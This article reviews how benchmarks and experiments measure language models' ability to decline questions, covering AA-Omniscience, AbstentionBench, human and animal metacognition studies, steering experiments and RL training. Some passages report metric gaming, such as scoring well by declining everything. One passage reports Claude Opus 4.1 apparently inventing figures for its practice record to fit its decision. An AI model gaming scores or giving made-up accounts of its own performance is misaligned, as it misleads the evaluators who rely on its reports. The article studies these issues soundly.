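The index deducts one point for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. In the 100-question example, the hallucination rate drops from 100% to 27% because the old model answered all 55 questions it did not get right, while the new one answered only 15 of them.

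Jackson and colleagues present the hallucination rate as the likelihood that a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one. This assumes that the model did not know the answer to any question it declined. In the example, the assumption holds under better monitoring, and the new model answers 27% of the questions it cannot solve. Under better solving, the model could have solved 30 of the 40 questions it declined. That leaves 25 questions it could not solve, and it gave wrong answers to 15 of them, or 60%, though the published rate would still be 27%.

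A model that declines every question gets a perfect hallucination rate of zero because it gives no wrong answers. Declining at random also lowers the rate. If a coin flip decided whether to withhold each of the old model's 100 answers, about 22 right and 28 wrong answers would remain, and the rate would fall from 100% to about 35%.

The index is harder to exploit in this way, but it can still be done. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always declined would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested because only three scored above zero. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

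In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' standings, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. A model of that size can hold few specialist facts, so it must have declined nearly every question. Declining may have been the right response. OpenAI observes that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence. A low hallucination rate is therefore easiest to achieve when a model has almost no right answers to tell apart from its wrong ones.

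The hallucination rate also affects a more prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that always declined to answer would earn that full 5%.

### Standings in November 2026

Version 1.1 of the benchmark, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, and added new ones. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version.

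At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (formerly called the index) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, at 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

With the two formulas, these figures are enough to work out roughly how Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 divided up the questions. (Rounding means that a row may not add up to exactly 100%.)

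| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

The models' ranking depends on the penalty for an error. Fable leads Gemini by nine points with no penalty but trails by eight with a one-point penalty. They tie at a penalty of about half a point, which is also the milder penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version.

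The table cannot show which model knows more. Gemini left 37 of every 100 questions unanswered, and it would match Fable's 68% by getting only about nine of those right. The table also cannot show which model better judges when its own answers are likely to be wrong. Withholding Fable's answers at random until it answered as few questions as Gemini would leave about 48% right and 15% wrong, far worse than Gemini's result. Withholding Fable's least confident answers might do much better, but the standings do not compare the models when both answer the same share of questions.

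Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, make a closer comparison because they are consecutive versions of one company's model. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis gave them accuracies of 56% and 55% respectively. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between the two. Since each model failed to get about 45% of the questions right, the newer one must have given about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. As in the SimpleQA comparison, the number of right answers was nearly the same and there were far fewer wrong ones, so the same explanations are possible.

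Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 on the first version of the benchmark (67.2% compared with 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%). The two models had the same index score.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% |

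Fable 5.1 gave 3.6 more right or wrong answers per 100 questions than its predecessor, Fable 5, split evenly between the two. Lower caution alone could explain that. If Fable 5 was about 50% sure of the questions it only just declined, answering them would add right and wrong answers in equal numbers and leave the index unchanged. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.1 knows more. If forced to answer every question, Fable 5 might get anywhere from 65% to 78% right, and Fable 5.1 from 67% to 76%. The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate also reflects a small change. Wrong answers rose by fewer than two per 100 questions, but the rate divides them by only the third of the questions that the model did not get right.

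### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain only questions with known answers. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that nobody should answer outright. They gathered 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions, along with answerable ones, and sorted them into six kinds.

| Kind of question | Why the model should not answer outright | Could a better model answer it? |
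|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists | Only by discovering the answer |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | No, but it could correct the mistake |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Yes, with newer training data |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | No |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail | No |
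| Underspecified intent | The question does not make clear what the user wants | No |

The question of how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram can't be answered without the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made similarly incomplete mathematics questions by taking word problems and deleting everything before the final question, including the numbers needed to solve them.

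Their main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model declined. They counted a reply as declining if it expressed doubt, added caveats or pointed out what was missing. A small language model made that judgement and agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample, so small differences between models mean little. Recall ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions that left out details about the patient. Larger models did hardly any better, and average recall barely changed across versions of Meta's Llama from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

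Training for reasoning made two models worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model it was made from, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B, its own starting model. The reasoning models declined 24% less often on average. Their recall fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects their training was meant to improve, while s1.1 became more accurate on the answerable questions. They often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for 4,096 tokens (word fragments) instead of 512 raised its accuracy further, but its recall did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the team varied its reasoning effort.

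Each pair shares an underlying model, so differences in size or original training data cannot explain the drop in recall. This comparison is therefore better evidence about cause than one between unrelated models. But recall could fall because a model is worse at detecting faulty questions or because it is more likely to answer them. Two further results suggest that a greater tendency to answer explains at least part of the drop.

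Kirichenko and colleagues added an instruction describing the situations in which a model should not answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then declined more of the unanswerable questions, without declining many more of the answerable ones, so they must have been able to tell many unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The researchers still doubt that an instruction can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. Their instruction asked for caution and also told the models which faults to look for.

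The reasoning models' written working also contained more doubt than their final answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they had identified the faulty questions, because they expressed doubt about answerable ones too. When the judge was given the working as well, it more often misclassified a reply to an answerable question as a refusal, particularly with s1.1, whose developers had trained it to write "Wait" and criticise itself. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) makes the stronger claim that reasoning models recognise internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't.

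### Unanswerable and unsolved

Declining an unanswerable question is a different skill from recognising that one has failed at an answerable one. If a question asks for a dog's dose but leaves out its weight, a careful reader can spot the omission without trying to work out the dose, and every model should respond in the same way. But one model may get the year of a treaty wrong while another gets it right, so the two should respond differently to the same question.

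In the psychologists' terms used earlier, spotting a faulty question is a type 1 judgement, about the world, and doubting one's own answer is a type 2 judgement. A model forced to answer questions that have no right answer can only get them wrong, so Type-2 AUROC, which needs both right and wrong answers to compare, can't be calculated for a set of such questions. A model could score perfectly on the dog question and others like it, then give confident wrong proofs for every hard theorem. Mixing faulty questions with answerable ones would also inflate a model's monitoring score, just as mixing trivial and impossible ones does.

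The boundary is not always clear. A stale question is unanswerable only for a model whose training ended too early, so declining it requires some self-knowledge. A question that had no agreed answer when the test was written may have one by the time a later model is tested.

Artificial Analysis gives models opposite instructions about declining on two of its benchmarks. On AA-Omniscience, it tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. On AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, a model may abandon a task only if the task is impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing. In its methodology, Artificial Analysis also instructs models about this option: "Do not use it to escape difficulty." A model that follows both sets of instructions perfectly will decline often on AA-Omniscience and almost never on AA-Briefcase, even though it knows the same things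 about itself on both.

The distinction also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. OpenAI's early reasoning models declined more SimpleQA questions than its ordinary models did, while Kirichenko and colleagues found on AbstentionBench that reasoning training reduced declining. Both findings can be true, because SimpleQA asks about facts that a model may not know, while AbstentionBench mostly asks questions that are flawed in some way. Differences between companies' training methods probably matter as well. Reasoning models from the same company can also differ widely. OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of SimpleQA questions, and its GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%.

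AbstentionBench tested models from 2025 or earlier. A more recent study, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), included both well-specified questions and questions missing a necessary detail. It measured hedging, meaning unprompted expressions of uncertainty. Models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gave an AUROC of only 0.56. Discarding every hedged answer would lower the share of wrong answers from about 44% to 40%.

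Models hedged on 27.3% of their wrong answers when the question lacked a detail and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance. Of 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first. Otherwise, the models asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing. So models in November 2026 still tended to fill gaps silently, as Kirichenko and colleagues had found in older models. The hedging results do not show how well the same models would choose which questions to decline if invited to.

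### What finished models leave open

Two finished models usually differ in size, training data, reward for guessing and instructions. Even consecutive versions from one company can differ in all four. If the newer model declines more often, a benchmark can measure the increase but cannot show which of these differences caused it.

Results listed under one model's name sometimes include output from others. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default safety routing, which passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. Those models wrote about 4% of the output across the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so a refusal or wrong answer in Fable's results may have come from one of them. The standings also list the same model separately at different levels of reasoning effort, so a comparison can change with the setting.

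Benchmarks also differ in what they count as declining. The AA-Omniscience grading instructions include a philosophy question whose answer is Carl Ginet. A model replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The instructions count this as not attempted, although the reply contains the right name. AbstentionBench would accept a caveat attached to a partial answer as declining, while *Wrong with Confidence* treats hedged answers as answers. A model that has learned to add caveats could therefore look much more self-aware on one benchmark and unchanged on another.

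Most importantly, these benchmarks rarely collect forced answers, which would narrow the range of explanations for why a model declined. AA-Omniscience asks each question once, with an instruction that invites the model to decline, and doesn't test what the model would have answered on the questions it declined. A second run that required an answer would cost little, since each answer is only a name, a date or a number.

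Artificial Analysis also runs HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions. The standard instructions ask every model for an answer and a confidence score. Those replies are nearly all a tester needs to calculate a Type-2 AUROC for each model and to compare an old model with a new one at matched coverage. The only result listed in the company's methodology is the share of correct answers, overall and for each half of the test.

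## Experiments that offer and withdraw the option to decline

An experimenter can avoid the differences between finished models by giving one subject the same questions twice, with and without the option to decline. Changing the penalty for errors then shows how far caution affects the result. Psychologists developed this design with people and animals, and the objections they met also apply to language models.

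### Forced and free recall in people

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied how people decide which memories to report, as a witness in court must. In their model, a person thinks of a best answer, estimates the probability that it is right (monitoring), and reports it only if the estimate reaches a threshold (control). A more cautious person sets a higher threshold.

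In the first experiment, 71 students answered 60 general-knowledge questions, either in their own words or by choosing from five options. They had to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer. They then took the same test again and could skip questions. Some earned one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The rest lost ten shekels for each wrong answer.

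| | Right, forced | Right, small penalty | Accuracy when answering, small penalty | Right, large penalty | Accuracy when answering, large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own words | 46.7% | 38.0% | 76.4% | 38.5% | 88.1% |
| Five options | 63.5% | 47.3% | 84.4% | 43.6% | 91.1% |

Only about 1% of answers changed between the two rounds, so accuracy rose because students left answers out, including some right ones, and not because they thought of better answers. The large-penalty group happened to know more to begin with. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty raised accuracy on the questions students answered from 81% to 89%, but cut the share of all questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%.

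The students' thresholds, estimated from their confidence ratings, averaged 0.61 with the small penalty and 0.84 with the large one. The rule λ/(1 + λ) gives ideal thresholds of 0.50 and 0.91, so the students were right to raise their thresholds for the larger penalty but didn't raise them enough. A single threshold for each student reproduced 92% of the decisions to answer or skip.

As people become more cautious about answering, each gain in accuracy means giving up more right answers. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person with perfectly calibrated confidence, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If this person answers only when their confidence is at least t, they answer a share 1 − t of the questions, get (1 + t)/2 of those right, and so get (1 − t²)/2 of all the questions right. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 lifts accuracy on the answered questions from 50% to 75% but loses a quarter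 of the right answers. Raising it again to 0.9 lifts accuracy to 95% but loses about three-quarters of the right answers that remained.

In a second experiment, they changed monitoring instead. Thirty students answered a mixture of ordinary questions, very hard ones and deceptive ones, such as naming the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The option to skip raised accuracy from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones. The students' thresholds were about the same for both kinds (0.68 and 0.63), but their confidence was a much worse guide to whether their answers to the deceptive questions were right. The averages imply that they submitted about 80% of their right answers and 10% of their wrong ones on the ordinary questions, compared with 64% and 32% on the deceptive ones.

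The deceptive questions were also harder. To remove that difference, Koriat and Goldsmith combined 12 ordinary questions with 18 very hard ones, so that students got only 11% right when forced to answer. When students could skip questions, they got 63% of the ones they answered right, three times the rate on the deceptive questions. This almost isolates the effect of monitoring on accuracy when answering, since capability and caution stay the same. However, the set mixes moderately difficult questions with nearly impossible ones, which makes anyone's monitoring look better. The original ordinary questions are safer evidence. On those, the rank correlation between confidence and being right was 0.90, compared with 0.26 on the deceptive questions.

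Even on the deceptive questions, students nearly always skipped the answers they felt least sure of. A close link between confidence and declining therefore does not show that declining is useful. That depends on whether confidence is also linked to being right.

The order of the tests also mattered. Students who took the forced test first set an average threshold of 0.75 when they were later allowed to skip, compared with 0.56 for those who began with the free test. This effect is easier to avoid with language models, because an experimenter can put each question to a model with nothing carried over from the earlier round.

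### Monkeys that could skip a test

Animals cannot say "I don't know", but they can turn down a test. In an experiment published by the psychologist Robert Hampton in 2001, rhesus macaques saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick out the matching picture. On some trials, they could skip the test and take a less attractive food reward. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that the monkeys were right more often on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not refuse. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an Arctic fox, the monkeys did worse after longer waits and skipped tests after long waits. When they could skip, however, they performed well even after long waits.

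The main objection to these experiments is that an animal may learn to avoid hard-looking tests without consulting its memory. Hampton illustrates this in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) with the first animal study, from 1995. A dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin used it mainly for tones close to 2,100 Hz. It may have sensed that it was unsure, or it may have learned that tones in that range seldom earned a reward.

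Hampton calls cues such as the pitch of a tone or the length of a wait public, because an onlooker could use them just as well. In his human example, if a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. But if a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can rely on your general expertise, and the friend's guess would be about as good as yours.

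One way to rule out public cues is to compare chosen and forced tests after the same wait. A monkey that used only the length of the wait would do no better on the tests it chose than on those it had to take, so the good performance of Hampton's monkeys after long waits suggests that they used something more. Another way is to change the pictures or conditions and see whether the animal still skips selectively before it can learn which new tests to avoid. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports later experiments in which monkeys also tended to decline when they had been given no picture to remember. Leaving out the picture changes what the monkey knows, but the picture's absence is also a visible cue.

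The timing of the option to decline also matters. If an animal sees the test and the skip button together and isn't strongly drawn to any answer, it may press the skip button because nothing else competes with it. Hampton calls this response competition. His 2001 experiment avoided it by making the monkeys choose whether to take the test before they saw it. Kornell, Son and Terrace avoided it by having monkeys answer first and then bet on whether they were right. The monkeys placed the riskier bet more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Betting also provides an answer on every trial.

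### GPT-4o with a fifth option

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) applied the design to four language models. They reported most fully on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, which the researchers had converted to multiple choice with four options and no way to decline. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, calibrated using 1,000 other questions.

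In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to decline. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In fact, every question had a correct answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% | 63.7% |
| Forced, with answers removed at random | 27.6% | 15.8% | 56.6% | 63.7% |
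| Free | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |

(The middle row is a calculation, as in the SimpleQA comparison.)

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it declined in the second. An increase in confidence of 10 percentage points lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other possible predictors. The first was the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. The second was how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, as a sign of how easy the fact was to look up. The third was a numerical summary of the question's wording and topic. With all the predictors in one statistical model, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other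 predictor.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o's declining depended on something like its own confidence, but confidence left much of the declining unexplained. A statistical model using confidence alone had a fit of 0.106, on a scale where 0 means it predicts no better than the overall rate of declining and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Adding all the other predictors raised the fit only to 0.139.

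GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only five percentage points higher than if the same number had been removed at random. Assuming it would have given the same answers in both phases, it submitted 47% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. Its choices of when to answer therefore had a Type-2 AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance (0.5).

GPT-4o's confidence should have let it choose much better which questions to answer. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for that confidence. If confidence follows bell curves and GPT-4o had withheld its least confident answers until the same 43.4% remained, about 94% of those would have been right. The 0.90 figure needs some caution, because the paper gives two different AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, 0.81 in one place and 0.62 in another. But even with an AUROC of 0.62, about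 73% of the remaining answers would have been right, more than GPT-4o achieved by its own choices.

The prompt may partly explain this. It warned that some questions had no correct option, which could have led GPT-4o to use the fifth option to mean "none of these" as well as "I'm not sure". "None of these" is a judgement about the question rather than about the model's own answer. The other models in the analysis declined between 27% and 82% of the time. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of the time.

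Response competition is a problem here too, because the model had to choose between the four answers and the option to decline in a single step. When its probability was spread across the four answers, declining could be the most probable choice without any separate judgement that the best answer was likely to be wrong.

One result from Kumaran and colleagues counts against this simple account. After the first phase, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be right, from "no chance" to "almost certain". This stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped to predict declining in all four models, even after they controlled for the probabilities and difficulty. The models' choices therefore seem to depend on more than how far one option's probability exceeded the others'. But as with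 the students and the deceptive questions, a signal can influence declining without predicting errors well.

### Changing the threshold and the confidence

In another phase, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose. Its confidence in the first phase still predicted which questions it declined, and confidence and the threshold had effects of similar size. We would expect this if the instruction changed caution but had little effect on monitoring.

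However, among the questions that GPT-4o answered, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the threshold. The model was also far too cautious, declining half the time at a threshold of just 46% when it was 80% confident. Stating a threshold in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, can therefore make a model more or less cautious without making it apply that threshold.

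The wording of the prompt also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%. A tester who tried only the original wording might have concluded that Gemma could not act on its confidence.

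Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence has a causal effect on declining by altering Gemma's internal activity while it read the questions. This technique, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to those the model computes at a chosen layer. They built the pattern from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. Gemma had strongly preferred its best answer to declining on half of these questions, and only slightly preferred it on the other half. The pattern was the difference in average activity between the two halves. The team then added it to or subtracted it from Gemma's activity on 500 other questions.

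| Steering | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards high confidence | 49.9% | 43.1% | 7.0% | 53.7% |
| Towards low confidence | 19.8% | 13.7% | 66.5% | 59.2% |

Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the time. Steering it from high to low confidence cut wrong answers by two-thirds, mostly because it answered less often. Randomly removing answers from the top row until 33.5% remained would leave 18.0% right and 15.5% wrong, nearly as good as the bottom row.

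The experiment shows that something inside Gemma controls how often it declines. It is less certain that this is confidence, because the researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's preference for its best answer with its preference for declining. The pattern may therefore contain a direct push towards or away from declining. Kumaran and colleagues calculated that 67% of the effect passed through changes in confidence and 26% through changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they counted the probability of declining as part of confidence, and Gemma always gave the response with the highest probability, so a shift in those probabilities is almost the same as a change in the decision. A pattern taken from the first phase, when Gemma had no option to decline, would have been a cleaner test. The team used the second phase because researchers usually take steering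 patterns from the setting in which they apply them.

The researchers also tested whether Gemma's activity during the first phase reflected its confidence. A simple statistical model could predict much of Gemma's confidence from its activity just before it answered, but almost none from its activity at the end of the question, before it had read the options. This matters for the surface-difficulty objection, because if Gemma's confidence depended only on how hard the question sounded, it should have been predictable by the end of the question. However, the options can also contain clues. For example, one question asked who had won an engineering award, and "Golden Gate" was among the four possible answers.

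### Delegating to a teammate

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models delegate questions instead of declining them. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt first shows 50 other questions and whether the teammate got each one right. A model that can tell what it knows should answer the questions it is likely to get right and delegate the rest. It should also delegate more when the teammate is better, and nearly all of the models did.

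Ackerman tested 17 models on science questions and factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Each model had first answered the same questions in an ordinary test without a teammate. This served as the forced-answer test, although some models declined short-answer questions even then. Ackerman left these questions out of the analysis, which is unfortunate because the study is about when models choose not to answer.

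The main measure was the correlation between getting a question right on the first test and choosing to answer it in the game. Ackerman controlled for anything that might make a question look hard, including its topic, its length, the type of answer it called for and experts' difficulty ratings where these existed. For models whose output probabilities were available, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right, and controlled for that estimate.

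Many models still showed a positive correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3 for any model on any of the four question sets. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation that remained after the controls. Newer models tended to do better, and few models showed the effect on all four sets.

Part of the problem was that the models' probabilities separated their right and wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues reported 0.90 for GPT-4o on similar questions. Ackerman therefore also measured how well a model's uncertainty on the first test predicted delegation, whether or not its answer was right. He measured uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the options. On multiple-choice questions, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. So, like the students, the models acted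 on their uncertainty more consistently than that uncertainty predicted their mistakes.

How difficult a question appeared was often at least as good a predictor of delegation as the model's own performance. For nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation, models delegated more of the kinds of question they were better at. Several models, for example, were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them.

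The models' level of caution also had a large effect. Some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models leaned towards answering in almost every comparison. Ackerman suggests that this tendency explains GPT-5's weak result. When a model rarely passes on a question, the experiment provides little evidence of whether it can tell which ones to pass on.

Delegation is worthwhile only if the team scores higher than both the model and the teammate would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did so on any set of questions, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most other teams did considerably worse than their better member would have alone.

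When the prompt left room for an explanation, models sometimes gave reasons for their choices, but these are poor evidence of how they decided. Claude Opus 4.1 said in one reply that it had answered 11 of the 50 practice questions correctly, and in others that it had answered 32 correctly. Ackerman suspects that it chose the figure to fit its decision. In one reply, it changed 32 right to 32 wrong, concluded that it was no better than its teammate, and answered the question itself.

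Ackerman also tried a simpler game with no teammate. As in the usual free-answer test with a penalty for errors, a right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost one and a pass earned nothing. Models' decisions to pass depended more on how hard they thought people would find the question than their decisions to delegate had. When models were asked directly how confident they were, their ratings also followed outward signs of difficulty more closely than delegation did. The usual ways of measuring whether a model knows its limits may therefore be more open to the surface-difficulty objection than the Delegate Game is.

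The newest models Ackerman tested date from August 2025, and Kumaran and colleagues tested only models that answered without reasoning first. Models that reason first are harder to test this way because, by the time they answer, they usually assign nearly all the probability to one option, which leaves little variation to compare with their decisions. In Ackerman's experiments, models appeared to do worse on the uncertainty-based measure in reasoning mode, but he attributes this to the lack of variation and does not conclude that they had no sense of their own confidence.

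### Questions that only look hard

A model could pass a free-answer test without detecting any of its own errors. Suppose 50 questions sound obscure and 50 sound familiar. When forced to answer, the model gets 10 of the obscure ones and 40 of the familiar ones right. If it declines every obscure question, its accuracy when answering rises from 50% to 80%, and its choices have an AUROC of 0.80. But a person who had never seen the model's answers could have made the same choices by reading the questions.

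For a user who only wants fewer wrong answers, this may be good enough. But it will fail on questions that sound easy and have a tempting wrong answer, like the one about the capital of Australia. It can also become outdated, because a model that has learned from human writing which questions people find hard may keep declining them after it can solve them. Results on the numerical questions in the Delegate Game suggest that this already happens to some extent.

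The human and animal experiments suggest controls for language models, and each removes a different alternative explanation.

| Why the subject might decline without checking its own answer | Control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It has learned to avoid certain conditions, such as long waits | Compare chosen and forced tests under the same conditions | Hampton's monkeys still did well on tests they chose after long waits |
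| No answer is strong enough to compete with declining | Ask for the decision before the answer | Ackerman's models still acted on their uncertainty, but less strongly |
| The question is hard for the model on average | Hold average accuracy constant | Confidence still predicted declining in GPT-4o |
| The question sounds hard to people | Hold the model's estimate of human difficulty constant | Ackerman's models still acted on their uncertainty, but only moderately |

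To separate the decision from the answer, Ackerman had models say only whether they would answer or delegate, and showed them the question again if they chose to answer. He ran this version on a few models that had done well in the main game.

Statistical controls can remove only what the researchers have measured. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for wording and topic with a summary that captured 23% of the variation in their numerical description of the questions. Their Wikipedia search found nothing for 320 of the 1,000 questions, so all 320 received a score of zero. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered a question correctly, not by how hard the question sounds. A question about an obscure footballer may sound very hard even if GPT-4o always gets it right. Ackerman's estimate of how hard questions are for people is closer to what the objection is about, but it came from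 the models themselves, which could have been wrong about people.

A stronger test gives the same questions to two models. If only the model that gets a question wrong declines it, the wording cannot explain the difference, but that model might be more cautious in general. The tester therefore needs some questions that only the first model gets right and others that only the second gets right. Models that decline based on how hard a question sounds will tend to decline the same questions, whichever model is right. Comparing one model's right and wrong attempts at the same question, as in the earlier example with ten answers to each, also rules out difficulty as the explanation.

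Repeated attempts would also help with a weakness of the two-round design. When Ackerman's models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they had given on the first test, compared with about 1% for the students. In the second phase of its test, GPT-4o still favoured its first-phase choice among the four answers only 82% of the time. A single forced answer is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model would have said on a question it declined. This makes models look worse than they were at declining questions they would have got wrong, and may explain part of GPT-4o's poor score.

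Hampton argues that the most powerful test is to control what the subject knows. An experimenter could teach a model a random half of a set of invented facts, then ask about all of them. Questions about the two halves would sound equally obscure, so if the model declined mainly those about the untaught half, it could not be relying on how hard they sounded.

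## Experiments that train models to decline

Training changes the model itself, as developers do between versions, whereas a prompt affects it for only one conversation. Comparing a model before and after training keeps its size and original training data fixed, so researchers can trace a change in declining to the reward they chose. If the model's AUROC or d′ rises while its accuracy on forced answers stays level, its monitoring has improved. Otherwise, the model may only have become more cautious or learned to avoid whole subjects.

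Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, a grader gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

### Ordinary training discourages declining

Developers usually train reasoning models by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining, so a wrong guess scores no worse than declining, as on most benchmarks. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models this way on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they invited the model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They then tested the models on problems with no solution, such as word problems that lacked a necessary number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set before training and 8% afterwards. The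 other three models declined 1% or less after training.

Other experiments have shown the same drop in declines. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with a reward that treated declines and errors alike. The model declined 15% of the test questions before training and none afterwards.

The evidence that ordinary training damages monitoring is weaker. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, rewarded a small model only for right answers. Its claims to know an answer were about as informative after training (d′ of 0.24) as before (0.20). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that ordinary training left Qwen2.5-7B almost always stating a confidence near 100%, and its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. But the same kind of training slightly raised the newer Qwen3-8B's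 AUROC on unfamiliar subjects, from 0.59 to 0.62. These models monitored poorly even before training, so ordinary training probably reduces declining mainly by making them less cautious. That would also explain why an instruction restored much of the declining in the reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

Shi and colleagues largely reversed the drop by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarding the model for declining those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of answerable school word problems, was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. That accuracy means it declined at most 15% of the GSM8K problems, so it could tell most answerable problems from unanswerable ones.

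That is a judgement about the question, however, and the published figures do not show whether the model also recognised its own failures. On a set of olympiad problems, its score fell from 25% to 23%, and the other 77% could be wrong answers, declines or a mix of both.

### A separate reward for declining

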